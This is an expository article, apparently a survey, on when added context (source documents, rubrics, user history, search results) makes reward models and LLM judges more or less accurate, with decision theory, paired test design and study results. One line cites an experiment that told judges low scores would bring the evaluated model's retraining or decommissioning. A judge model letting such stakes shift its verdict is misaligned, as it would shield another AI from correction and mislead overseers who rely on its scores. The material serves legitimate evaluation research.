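# When Extra Context Makes Reward Models and LLM Judges Worse

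## Reward models, LLM judges and the context they are given

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores or compares the outputs of other AI systems. The two main kinds are reward models and large language model (LLM) judges. Reward models learn from preference data, records of which of two responses a person or another model preferred, and return a score. LLM judges are LLMs prompted in ordinary language to assess another model's output, sometimes after extra training to do so. Companies and researchers use both because human grading is slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which mostly count the words an output shares with a reference text, work poorly for open-ended writing.

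An evaluator reads at least the user's request and the candidate response being evaluated. Context is anything else its builders give it, such as the source article for a summary, a reference answer, a list of marking criteria or the user's past conversations. Builders add context because they expect it to improve the evaluator's verdicts, and it often does. But sometimes the evaluator makes more mistakes with the added context. According to decision theory, this should not happen if the evaluator uses its information well.

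### What the evaluators are

Developers usually build a scalar reward model from an ordinary language model. They replace the token-prediction head, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next word, with a linear head that turns the same state into a single number (*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, 2025). *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) writes this score as u · h(q, y), where h(q, y) is the vector of internal values the model produces when it reads request q and response y, and u is a vector of learned weights. Training adjusts the model so that the preferred response in each pair tends to score higher, typically using the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference. A score therefore means little until it is compared with the score of another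 response to the same request.

The formula has no term for context, so users who want a standard scalar model's score to reflect an article have to paste the article in with the request. Even then, the score may not reflect it.

A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, often after critiquing the response. In one variant, developers ask the model whether the response is good and use the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the score.

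An LLM judge works much the same way, except that its behaviour comes mainly from instructions. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) defines it as a function J(x, C), where x is the item under evaluation, C is the context supplied with it, and the result is a score, a preference or a critique. The survey is mostly about newer judges that gather their own evidence by running code or searching the web. Whoever writes the prompt decides what an ordinary judge reads.

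The distinction between generative reward models and LLM judges is unclear. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) classifies both general-purpose models acting as judges and models trained specifically for judging as generative reward models. When studying the effect of context, the label matters less than the kind of input the evaluator was trained on. A standard reward model's training inputs contain only requests and responses.

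### Where the verdicts go

Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a language model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Zhong and colleagues write that developers also use reward models to filter training data, keeping only the highest-scoring examples, and to choose among several outputs when the language model is in use. In "best-of-N" sampling, for instance, a system might generate sixteen answers and show the user only the one with the top score.

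LLM judges' preferences also determine which of two systems ranks higher on a benchmark. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring after deployment as another use, since a judge can check far more live output than a company's staff could read. Some systems send the judge's criticisms of a response back to the model that wrote it, so that the model can revise it.

An evaluator's mistakes can do more harm in training than in choosing among sixteen answers. A wrong choice affects only one answer, but if the training signal is consistently mistaken, the trained model learns to produce whatever the evaluator wrongly rewards.

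### How to score the evaluator

An evaluator can score one response on its own (pointwise evaluation) or choose the better of two (pairwise evaluation). A scalar reward model scores one response at a time, but its scores can easily be used to compare pairs. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, has the reward model score each response separately and counts the higher-scoring one as the model's choice. Generative models can do either kind of evaluation, and in pairwise use they normally read both responses at once.

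Reading both at once creates a problem of its own. Many judges favour a response because of where it stands in the prompt. *Judging the Judges*, a study of this position bias in 15 LLM judges, found that chance does not explain it and that its size varies a good deal from judge to judge and task to task. Researchers therefore often present each pair twice, in both orders, and report consistent accuracy, the share of pairs that the evaluator judges correctly both times. A judge that always picks the response in first place gets half of its individual verdicts right and has a consistent accuracy of zero. One that tosses a coin each time gets 25%. (For a scalar reward model the order makes no difference, so one that scored at random would still reach about 50%. Comparing the two types on this measure takes some care.)

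Pointwise pass-or-fail verdicts need other measures. If 90 out of 100 responses are sound, an evaluator that passes everything is right 90% of the time but catches none of the faulty ones. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of faulty responses caught and the share of sound responses passed. The evaluator that passes everything then scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, the same as chance.

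The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable responses, or parts of them, that the evaluator calls faulty. It matters because an evaluator can always catch more faults by flagging more. In *PersEvalBench*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) asked evaluators whether a response used a user's history properly, used too little of it, or used parts that should not apply. A dummy evaluator that always gave the last answer was credited with catching 67.7% of the errors, slightly more than the 66.5% for Kimi K2.5, a capable language model. But the dummy's false alarm rate was 100%, compared with 24.6% for Kimi. Adding context can likewise increase both the faults an evaluator catches and its false alarms, so a rise in faults caught does not by itself show that the context helped.

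### Kinds of context

Common practice varies. According to Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, general-purpose judges usually get the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with criteria or a model answer, while judges that check summaries or search-based answers also get the underlying text. Standard templates have no place for the instructions and policies that the judged system was working under, or for the tools it called. The main things a builder might add are these:

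- A source document is material the response was supposed to rest on. Xu and colleagues give a question about the first pick in a basketball draft, with a passage on the 2015 draft. One of the two responses adds a claim about 2018 that the passage does not support.
- A reference answer is an answer already known to be acceptable, there for comparison, such as the worked solution to a maths problem.
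- A rubric is a list of criteria. Long instructions and policies do the same job. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, imagine a safety policy that declares alcohol unsafe, under which a judge ought to fail an ordinary question about wine.
- User history covers past conversations and stated preferences. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user first insists on online-only options and later changes to a hybrid format. A response that still follows the old requirement uses real information that has expired.
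- Background notes explain something the evaluator may not know. Alloula and colleagues suggest an invented slang word, "alky", with a note that it means alcohol and that people use it to get around keyword filters.
- Earlier scores are verdicts from a previous round or another evaluator, for example a line recording that the response got 4 out of 10 last time.
- Stated consequences describe what will follow from the verdict. Gupta, Nair and colleagues, in *Context Over Content*, told judges that low scores would lead to the evaluated model's retraining or decommissioning.

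Any of these can be a distractor, which is context that has no bearing on the correct verdict. For example, a search system might fetch a passage about the wrong draft.

Some items on the list, such as a policy, a source document or a user's history, help determine the correct verdict. Kumar and colleagues describe a case in which nobody could have judged well without the source. A user asked for the average cost of adding a second storey to a house. The answering system found three passages and replied that it could not work out a figure from them. A judge that saw only this reply found no fault with it in three separate runs, and the reply does look commendably cautious. The same judge flagged the reply when it was also given the passages, since one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

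A reference answer or an earlier score is evidence about the correct verdict but doesn't change it. The same is true of a note explaining slang, which helps the evaluator understand the request. A sentence about retraining has no bearing on whether a response is harmful, so a good judge would ignore it.

### Why more information should not hurt

Philosophers of probability have long asked why anyone should prefer a judgement based on more evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered the question in a 1967 note. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof, which also applies to evaluators if its terms are renamed.

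Suppose an evaluator has read the response and has to return one of several verdicts j. It earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so its expected payoff is simply its expected accuracy. The context might turn out to contain any of several things, k. Write f(j, k) for the probability that the context turns out to be k and verdict j is correct. An evaluator without the context must settle on one verdict whatever k would have been, and the best it can do is

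maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

An evaluator with the context can choose afresh for each k, which gives it

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k).

The second quantity is never smaller than the first, because returning the same verdict for every k is still an option. It is strictly larger unless one verdict is best, or tied for best, for every k. Free information therefore never lowers expected performance, and raises it whenever it would change the decision for the better.

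Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one source of observations more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any expected loss attainable with the other is also attainable with it. A response with its context is more informative in this sense than the response alone, because the decision-maker can ignore the context. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) states the general result in terms of "garbling", which means passing a signal through a process that adds noise. Deleting the context is an extreme case of garbling, which can lower expected performance or leave it unchanged but cannot raise it.

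An example shows how a real evaluator can fall short. Suppose the correct verdict is "acceptable" half the time and "faulty" the other half. Reading the response gives a signal that is right in 70% of cases, whichever verdict is correct. The context gives a signal that is right in 60%, and its errors are independent of the first signal's.

| Signal from the response | Signal from the context | Share of cases |
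|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% |
| right | wrong | 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% |
| wrong | right | 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% |

When the signals agree, a judge follows both and is right in 42 cases. When they disagree, an ideal judge sides with the response, which is right in 28 of those 46 cases, and scores 42 + 28 = 70%. A judge that always follows the context scores 42 + 18 = 60%. One that splits the disagreements evenly scores 42 + 23 = 65%, five points lower than it would have scored without the context.

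In general, if the two accuracies are r and c, and w is the share of disagreements in which the evaluator follows the context, its accuracy is (1 − w)r + wc. With the figures above, a fall from 70% to 67% would mean that the evaluator follows the weaker signal in three out of ten disagreements.

The ideal judge gains no accuracy here, because the weaker signal never overturns the stronger one. But comparing the signals does show how reliable each verdict is. The judge is right 78% of the time when they agree and 61% when they disagree, which would help someone decide which cases to send to a human. The ideal judge would also gain accuracy if the signal from the response varied in strength. Suppose half the responses are easy, with a signal that is right 90% of the time, and half are opaque, with a signal that is right 50% of the time. The average is still 70%, but an ideal judge uses the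 response signal on the easy half and the context signal on the opaque half, and reaches 75%. The judge that splits its disagreements evenly stays at 65%. A result of "no change" can therefore mean that the evaluator missed a gain that a better one would have made.

Good's theorem assumes that the decision-maker is sure it will update correctly on what it learns and then choose the best option, and that making the observation does not alter the facts. Skyrms points out these conditions in *The Value of Knowledge* and shows that the result fails in a version of decision theory that treats one's own choice as evidence about the state of the world. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion false because of what the proof presupposes. These objections matter little for judging, because whether a summary contradicts its source does not depend on the verdict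 or on whether the judge has read the source.

A more important caveat is that Good's result concerns the decision-maker's own expectations, which can be wrong, whereas a test of an evaluator counts actual errors. Torsell credits the logician Janina Hosiasson with arguing in 1931 that more evidence never lowers the actual gains over many cases if the probabilities behind the decisions match real frequencies. An evaluator that assigns its context a 90% chance of being right, when the true figure is 60%, has no such guarantee. The guarantee also applies only to averages, so misleading context will still cause even an ideal judge to get some individual cases wrong.

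Even unreliable context would not, on average, harm an ideal Bayesian judge that knew how unreliable it was. No existing evaluator is an ideal Bayesian, so this doesn't predict what a given model will do, but it does narrow down the possible causes of a failure. If adding context really lowers accuracy, either the evaluator misused the context or processing the extra text itself impaired its judgment.

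### Three explanations

Distraction and over-weighting are the most direct possible explanations. In the example, this means w is too high. The evaluator may give too much weight to context that is relevant but weak, like an earlier score from a poor judge. Irrelevant context may also shift the verdict because it is vivid or close in topic. If this is the main cause, a single sentence could be enough to make verdicts worse, and irrelevant text should make them much worse. Alloula and colleagues found that irrelevant notes caused no notable drop in performance among their safety judges, which is some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation.

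The train–test mismatch explanation is that extra context hurts because the evaluator was not trained on inputs like it. A scalar reward model trained only on requests and responses has not learned how to use three pages of user history, so its score may shift for reasons unrelated to what the history contains. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) left user profiles out of its main tests of reward models for this reason. If this explanation is right, even excellent context can hurt, and the remedy is to train the evaluator on the kind of input it will receive in use. A general-purpose LLM judge should be affected less than a scalar model because it has learned from much more varied text.

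Extra context also makes the input longer, and a long input may be harder to use whatever it contains. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and software has to cut whatever does not fit. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that judges were more accurate on examples that fit the window whole than on examples that had to be cut, though longer examples may also be harder. Even when nothing is cut, the decisive sentence may carry less weight among thousands of others. If length itself is the problem, neutral filler should do about as much harm as real context of the same length.

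These causes are hard to separate in practice because a raw user history is long, mostly irrelevant and very unlike a reward model's training data. The same difficulty arises in question answering, a neighbouring task. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which documents a language model of that name, reports that irrelevant documents cut the model's accuracy by 30–40% relative to no documents, but by only 10% after training on examples that included such documents. The drop looks like distraction, but changing the training data removed most of it, as would be expected if mismatch were the cause.

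## How to test whether a piece of context helps

The basic test is to have an evaluator judge the same responses with and without the context, then compare both sets of verdicts with trusted labels. The hard part is keeping everything else the same and separating the effect of the context's content from the effect of a longer input.

### Fixing the items, the judge and the prompt

The tester first needs a set of labelled responses, some faulty and some sound. The annotators should have the true context when they label them. An annotator who had not read the passages about the cost of a second storey would have labelled the cautious answer sound, and a judge that correctly flagged it would be marked wrong.

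The test also needs items on which the context could make a difference. Alloula and colleagues gave safety judges notes explaining slang and events from after July 2024, which were mostly absent from the judges' training. The notes raised the judges' F1 score, which combines the share of faults caught with the share of flagged faults that are real, by 0.06 on average. Similar notes on regional terms in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese did not help consistently, probably because the judges already knew the terms. Someone who tested only the regional items might have concluded that explanatory notes are useless.

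The test should use the same judge that will do the actual grading, because the effect of context can differ between models. The same notes on recent slang raised one model's score by 0.09 and slightly lowered another's.

The prompts being compared should differ only in the context. Kumar and colleagues kept their main prompts byte-identical except for the block that held the source. In a side experiment, the prompts also differed in wording. A judge that read only the answer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.790, compared with 0.645 for one that also read the user's question, but they could not say whether the question or the wording caused the difference.

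Language models can also give different verdicts on the same input. Alloula and colleagues ran each judge with five random seeds. Kumar and colleagues took three samples per item and repeated some whole experiments. Three runs of one experiment gave balanced accuracies of 0.552, 0.555 and 0.551, so a difference of half a percentage point between two versions of that prompt would be very weak evidence that one is better. Running the no-context version twice is a simple way to measure how many verdicts change on identical input.

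### Four versions of the input

Researchers call each version of the input an arm of the experiment. A full test has four:

- In the no-context arm, the evaluator reads only the request and the response.
- In the true-context arm, it also reads the material that belongs to that item.
- In the swapped arm, it reads another item's context, of the same kind and about the same length.
- In the cut arm, it reads the true context without the part that bears on the verdict.

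The difference between true context and no context is the net effect, which is enough for deciding whether to include the context. The other arms help explain the result. If swapped context does as much harm as true context, the cause is more likely to be length or an unfamiliar format than the content of the true context. If only the true context does harm, the evaluator is probably giving its content too much weight. If cut context helps as much as true context, the gain did not come from the part that was supposed to matter.

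Swapped context does more than add length, because a judge told that a passage is the source may reasonably object to every claim the passage doesn't support. When Kumar and colleagues swapped sources, their judge caught more errors than it had with no source, but it also made many more false complaints. Measuring the effect of length alone requires text that is unrelated to the response and isn't presented as evidence about it.

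The swapped arm is worth including because, although irrelevant notes barely affected the safety judges in Alloula and colleagues' tests, other judges are less robust. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), judges compared two responses written by the same model, with attached labels that carried no relevant information. The labels still shifted verdicts towards the side they favoured, by 0.42 for a Gemma model and 0.49 for a Mistral model, where 0 would mean no effect. With a different judging procedure, the shift was 0.01 or less.

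In one condition, Kumar and colleagues removed the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge still found 87.0% of the errors, down from 92.7%, but mostly without the evidence that would justify flagging them, and its false complaints nearly tripled. Cutting also shortens the input, so a careful test includes a version with the same amount of irrelevant material removed, as Liu and colleagues did with user histories.

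In pairwise tests, each of the four arms should be run in both response orders, which gives eight verdicts per pair. Liu and colleagues' evaluators chose the same response in both orders for 90.5% of pairs, so the verdict depended on order in nearly one pair in ten. Context could change how strongly a judge favours whichever response comes first, and a tester who used only one order might mistake that for a change in how the judge rates the responses themselves.

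### Faults caught and false alarms

Because context can raise both rates at once, the tester has to report the share of faults caught and the false alarm rate separately.

The dummy evaluator in Liu and colleagues' benchmark read nothing and always answered that the response used information that should not apply. The scoring still gave it credit for 273 of the 403 faulty responses (67.7%). Its answer was correct for 151 of them. Another 122 relied on the wrong piece of information or gave it the wrong weight, and for these the scoring accepted either error verdict.

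The share of errors caught can mislead about real evaluators too. Kimi K2.5 caught slightly more errors than GLM-5, 66.5% against 64.3%, but had twice the false alarm rate, 24.6% against 12.2%. GLM-5 therefore has the higher balanced accuracy, 76% against 71%. The dummy, which rejected every sound response, gets 34%. Adding two constant verdicts to any test, one that always says "faulty" and one that always says "sound", takes little effort and shows what score is possible without judging the responses.

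### Testing the paired differences

Because every arm uses the same items, the tester can compare verdicts item by item. McNemar's test does this for right-or-wrong outcomes. It ignores the items where the two arms did equally well and looks only at those where one succeeded and the other failed. If the context made no difference, such items should split about evenly between the arms, like coin tosses. With b items gained and c items lost, the test statistic is approximately

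z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

and a value beyond ±1.96 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

Kumar and colleagues applied the test to RAGTruth, a collection of answers written from source material, in which people had marked the errors. Their sample had 562 marked errors in 400 answers. The same judge looked for the errors with and without the source material.

| | Found with the source | Missed with the source |
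|---|---|---|
| Found without the source | 341 | 25 |
| Missed without the source | 173 | 23 |

The judge found 173 errors only with the source and 25 only without it. The gain is (173 − 25) / 562 = 0.263, and z is about 10.5, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The approximation is poor when few items change, so the tester should then calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares detectors of AI-written text, uses the exact version when fewer than 25 items change.

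McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent, and several errors in one answer may not be. Kumar and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole answers, which gave an interval of 0.219 to 0.307 for the gain. (Treating all 562 errors as independent gives the same interval, so here the precaution made no difference.)

A much larger uncertainty comes from the scoring. The judge wrote its complaints as free text, and the result above relies on a small language model to decide whether a complaint referred to a marked error. Kumar and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which counted an error as found if the judge's complaint quoted overlapping text. Under that rule, the judge found 95% of errors without the source and 92% with it. The gain of 0.263 became a loss of 0.028, which could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

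A plausible cause of the reversal is that, without the source, the judge quoted a lot of text, so its quotations often overlapped with a marked error even when the complaint was about something else. This is a reason to prefer the language model's decisions, which did fairly well in checks by Kumar and colleagues. The model accepted only 3 of 300 complaints paired with errors from unrelated RAGTruth answers, and a second model agreed with 92% of its decisions without the source and 96% with the source. But no person read the decisions. A tester can avoid having to match complaints to errors by using items with one label per claim or response, because the verdict can be compared directly with the label. The source clearly helped when Kumar and colleagues ran this kind of test.

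McNemar's test should be run separately on the faulty and the sound items, since context can improve one rate and worsen the other.

### How many items the test needs

Suppose an evaluator judges 1,000 items and gets 700 right without the context and 680 right with it. An unpaired test treats these as results from two unrelated sets of items:

z = 0.02 / √(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 1,000) ≈ 1.0.

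On that evidence the drop could easily be chance. Now suppose the item-by-item record shows that the context turned 50 right verdicts wrong and 30 wrong verdicts right. The paired test gives

z = (50 − 30) / √(50 + 30) ≈ 2.2,

which is clear by the usual standard. The data are the same, but the paired test no longer counts the varying difficulty of the other 920 items as noise.

The result depends on how many verdicts change as well as on the net drop. With 160 lost and 140 gained, accuracy would still fall by two points, but z would be only about 1.2. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the two accuracies alone, so any report should also give the counts of lost and gained verdicts.

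Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets out how to plan the size of such a test. If d is the share of items whose outcome changes and δ is the net change in accuracy, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect is about

N = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ².

With d = 0.08 and δ = 0.02, this comes to roughly 1,560 items. The test with 1,000 items had only about a 61% chance of detecting a change of that size, so its clear result was partly luck. An unpaired test would need around 8,400 items in each arm. These numbers apply to each rate separately, so detecting a two-point change in false alarms, with the same share of verdicts changing, requires roughly 1,560 sound responses, not 1,560 responses in total.

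Across 40 comparisons between language models, Kotawala found that pairing cut the required sample size by a median factor of 2.15. The reduction is probably larger when an evaluator is compared with itself, because more of its verdicts stay the same. For three of the five standard calculators Kotawala examined, applying the textbook correction for pairing to the unpaired answer gives half the correct sample size.

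Related items can greatly increase the number of questions a test needs. For one pair of models, Kotawala's estimate rose from 432 questions to 13,621 after allowing for the gap between the models being concentrated in certain subjects. An evaluator's user histories or source documents could cluster in the same way, for example if many responses share one article.

### When the context itself is incomplete

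So far the true context has been correct, but in practice it may not be. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested judges with an incomplete record of which technical standards had replaced which. The judges had to decide whether an answer cited a standard that was still in force. The standards came from the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose publisher keeps an exact list of replacements, so the labels needed no annotators. The judges always read the titles, dates and abstracts of an older and a newer document, and in some conditions they also read a line from the incomplete record.

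For each of 48 replacements, Shah and colleagues built four matched answers:

- The fault cites the old document on a date after its replacement.
- The control cites the new document on the same date, which is correct.
- The date control cites the old document on a date before the new one existed, which is also correct.
- The decoy cites an older document that a newer one updated but did not replace, so it is still in force.

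The fault and the date control differ only in the date. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults, about as many as the strongest judges. But it also objected to 43 of 48 date controls. It was flagging almost any old document, which the fault results alone would not have shown.

With a correct record, the four main judges each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple program that looks up the cited document in the record also catches all 48, so this result doesn't show whether the judges read the documents. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the links from the record, so that for 24 of the faults it listed the replaced document as "in force", although the judges still had both texts.

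| Judge | Faults caught, texts only (of 24) | With incomplete record | With record and warning | Decoys flagged, texts only (of 48) | With incomplete record | With record and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

All four judges lost catches and gained none. They passed most of the missed answers without any objection. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, returned no judge to its earlier level. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the catches for three judges, but their false alarms on decoys also returned. These three seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, without weighing the two case by case.

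Shah and colleagues counted a fault as caught only if the judge said that the cited document had been replaced. This rule matters most on correct answers. When Claude read only the texts, it objected to 19 of the 48 controls that cited the new document, but never because it thought the document was out of date. Counting every objection would have given it a false alarm rate of 40% instead of 0%.

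With only 24 items, at least six have to change, all in the same direction, before an exact McNemar test reaches the 5% level (2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03). Running many tests means each one needs stronger evidence, because some will look significant by chance. With the warning, Claude caught eight faults that it had missed with the incomplete record alone, and it missed none that it had caught without the warning. The p-value for this comparison is 0.008 on its own but 0.062 after adjustment for the twelve tests in that group.

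The choice of items also made a large difference. In the pilot, which deleted different links, Claude had kept 10 of its 11 catches. Shah and colleagues therefore repeated the main comparison with a second random set of deletions, half of which were new. All four judges lost catches again, so the drop looks real for these judges and documents, but 24 items are too few to tell which judge loses the most.

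## Source documents

A judge that hasn't seen the source document is unlikely to notice when a well-written response misreports it. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection in which people have labelled whether a document supports each claim. Each judge assessed every claim once with the document and once without it. Their balanced accuracy rose from between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, a little above chance, to between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

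The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest judge, rose on all eleven datasets in the collection. It wrongly rejected 15% of supported claims, down from 43%. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.575 to 0.795, which implies that it also caught more of the unsupported claims, roughly 74% instead of 58%.

Paying for a better judge didn't make up for the missing source document. Claude Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini, but scored only 0.587 without the document. The same happened on RAGTruth, where Kumar and colleagues scored the judges by how much the text they flagged overlapped with the errors people had marked. Opus had an F1 score of 0.217 without the source, while Gemini had 0.336 with it. Judges without the source flagged 73–80% of the text in answers that contained no errors.

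On RAGTruth, using the better judge made more difference once the judges had the source. Opus then scored 0.476, well ahead of Gemini. On LLM-AggreFact, the three judges stayed close together even with the document. Three models are too few to show how well a judge could possibly do without the source. A model that knows more might recognise more false statements about the world, but it still wouldn't know what a company's internal report says.

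Checking the answer for internal contradictions didn't help either. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge that couldn't see the source a tool for this check, which can miss errors because a consistent answer can still contradict its source. The judge then made fewer false complaints, but the share of errors it found fell from 65% to 30%.

On news summaries from a dataset called FRANK, the whole benefit of the article was a reduction in false alarms. Without the article, Gemini found 93% of the faulty sentences but also flagged 80% of the sound ones. With it, Gemini found 84% and flagged 31%, and balanced accuracy rose from 0.565 to 0.769. (Adding a human-written reference summary beside the article undid most of the improvement.)

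### Revising on a judge's feedback

Missing material does more damage when a system acts on the judge's complaints. Kumar and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a set of instructions whose requirements a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. Two small open models wrote 1,080 responses, which met 84% of the 1,664 requirements. The models then revised their responses, and the program checked them again, so the result didn't depend on any judge's opinion.

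In one version, the models revised using feedback from a judge that was given the response but not the instruction, and they met only 70% of the requirements. They met 87% when told to revise without feedback. The models had the instruction in both cases, so the difference came from the judge's feedback. They fixed 90 requirements and broke 331 with the feedback, compared with 98 fixed and 56 broken without it. The feedback was wrong about 185 of the 331 broken requirements, and the models broke the other 146 while editing something else.

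Most real judges can see at least some of the request. In a follow-up on 300 of the responses, the judge read the user's request without its checkable requirements, as if a developer had put them in a separate system prompt. Revising the responses using the judge's feedback lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points, and two repeats gave nearly the same figure. Plain revision of the same responses raised the share by 6 points.

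With the judge that saw only the response, the share of requirements met on these 300 responses fell from 85% to 73% after one round of the process, 71% after two, and 68% after three.

Kumar and colleagues ran the same experiment on factual questions, where the judge saw the question but not the supporting text, and on arithmetic problems, where it saw the solution but not the problem.

| After one round of revision | Requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic solved correctly |
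|---|---|---|---|
| Before revising | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Feedback from a judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Feedback from a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Automatic check of what had failed | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The feedback was clearly worse than no feedback only on IFEval. The two were about equally bad on factual questions, and revision without feedback did by far the most harm on arithmetic. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread an instruction to see what it missed but has nothing to consult after finishing a calculation, so a request to revise leads it to change correct answers.

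Gemini gave the feedback in the table. When Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it instead, feedback without the material lowered all three results, as Gemini's had, by 9.2, 7.3 and 3.7 points, although the arithmetic loss could be due to chance. With the material, Haiku's feedback raised the results by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points, much more than Gemini's did.

### Where the true source adds little

The right document doesn't always help. On HaluEval, a collection of correct and deliberately false outputs, the supporting text raised Gemini's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.852 for answers to questions. Accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 for dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 for summaries of long documents, and either of these smaller gains could be due to chance. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the summarized documents were too long for the judge to use.

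Judges found a smaller share of translation errors when they were given the source text. Professional translators had marked the errors in translations from English into German and Russian. With the English original in the prompt, the share that Gemini found fell by 7.4 percentage points for German and 10.7 for Russian. Kumar and colleagues had predicted a gain, especially for omissions, which are hard to spot without the original. Their explanation is that the original made the judge focus on whether the translation kept the meaning, which it had to assess in a language it reads less well than English. They didn't test this, and they tried only one family of judges. The figures also count only the errors found, so the judge might have raised fewer false alarms too, as it did on the news summaries.

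Before looking at the scores, Kumar and colleagues also sorted 49 types of error from four datasets by where the evidence for the error lies. Including the source lowered the share of errors found by an average of 10 points when the evidence was entirely in the output, and raised it by an average of 21 points when the evidence was entirely outside it. The correlation between where the evidence lies and the change in the share found was 0.65, or 0.58 without the two translation pairs. Someone deciding whether to include a source could start by asking whether a careful reader would need it to see the faults that matter. However, the translation results show that a judge can do worse with the source even when a careful reader would need it.

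### Judges that search for evidence

An open factual question often has no source document, so some judges search the web. The search results are only evidence about the right verdict and may be irrelevant or false.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) presents a judge that first assesses whether a tool would help evaluate the responses. For factual text, it splits each response into separate claims and searches the web for each one. For code and maths, it can run programs. If no tool seems useful, it falls back on an ordinary judge.

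The fact-checking test used 100 pairs of long answers, with one to three factual errors added to one answer in each pair. With a short prompt asking which answer was better, GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. A more detailed prompt, which told GPT-4o to write its own answer first, reached 78% without tools and 80% with them. The better prompt alone therefore provided most of the apparent benefit of searching. Human annotators agreed with the correct label 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie.

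The tools lowered agreement with the correct labels on some tasks:

- On simple coding problems, agreement fell by up to 9 points. The stronger judges were already above 97% without tools, and Findeis and colleagues suspect that running the code added noise.
- On general chat and safety tasks, which the tools were not meant for, the loss was at most about 2 points. The judge had fallen back on the ordinary method in 74% of these cases.
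- On 116 hard maths problems, the detailed prompt without tools beat every version with tools. On another maths benchmark, though, tools raised the same prompt from 88% to 93%.

Findeis and colleagues read 30 of the failures on chat and safety tasks and found that the judge had picked the wrong tool in nine. For example, when the right choice was the response that refused a dangerous request, the judge fact-checked both responses and chose the more accurate one. The fact-check may have been correct, but it was irrelevant to whether the request should be refused.

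GPT-4o was also given the tools directly, without the steps for deciding when and how to use them. On four datasets, its results were about the same as without tools or worse, partly because it often failed to give its verdict in the required format. The models tested are well behind those of late 2026, which may handle tools better.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, let the judge search only when it was unsure. The judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct and gives a first verdict v₁ from memory. Its uncertainty U₁ comes from the probabilities it assigned to the possible verdicts. If U₁ is too high, the judge tries again with the top three search results in its prompt, which gives v₂ and U₂. The system returns

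v₁ if U₁ ≤ t₁,

v₂ if U₁ > t₁ and U₂ ≤ t₂,

and no verdict otherwise. Badshah and colleagues chose the limits t₁ and t₂ on labelled examples, so as to accept as many verdicts as possible while keeping the estimated error rate, with a margin for sampling error, below a target.

With a target error rate of 20%, Qwen3-8B, a small judge, could return a verdict on only 7% of answers to NQ-Open questions without searching, but on 82% with searching. When a larger model had written the answers, the share rose from 22% to 47%. These figures are shares of verdicts accepted, so they don't show how much more accurate the judge became. Many of its verdicts without searching may have been correct but too uncertain to accept.

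Search results made the judge less certain in 14–29% of cases. That may be appropriate when pages conflict, and the second limit excludes the most uncertain of these verdicts. Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for two sets of questions about three months later. Fewer than half of the pages overlapped with the earlier results, but error rates stayed below the target.

### What the judge already knows

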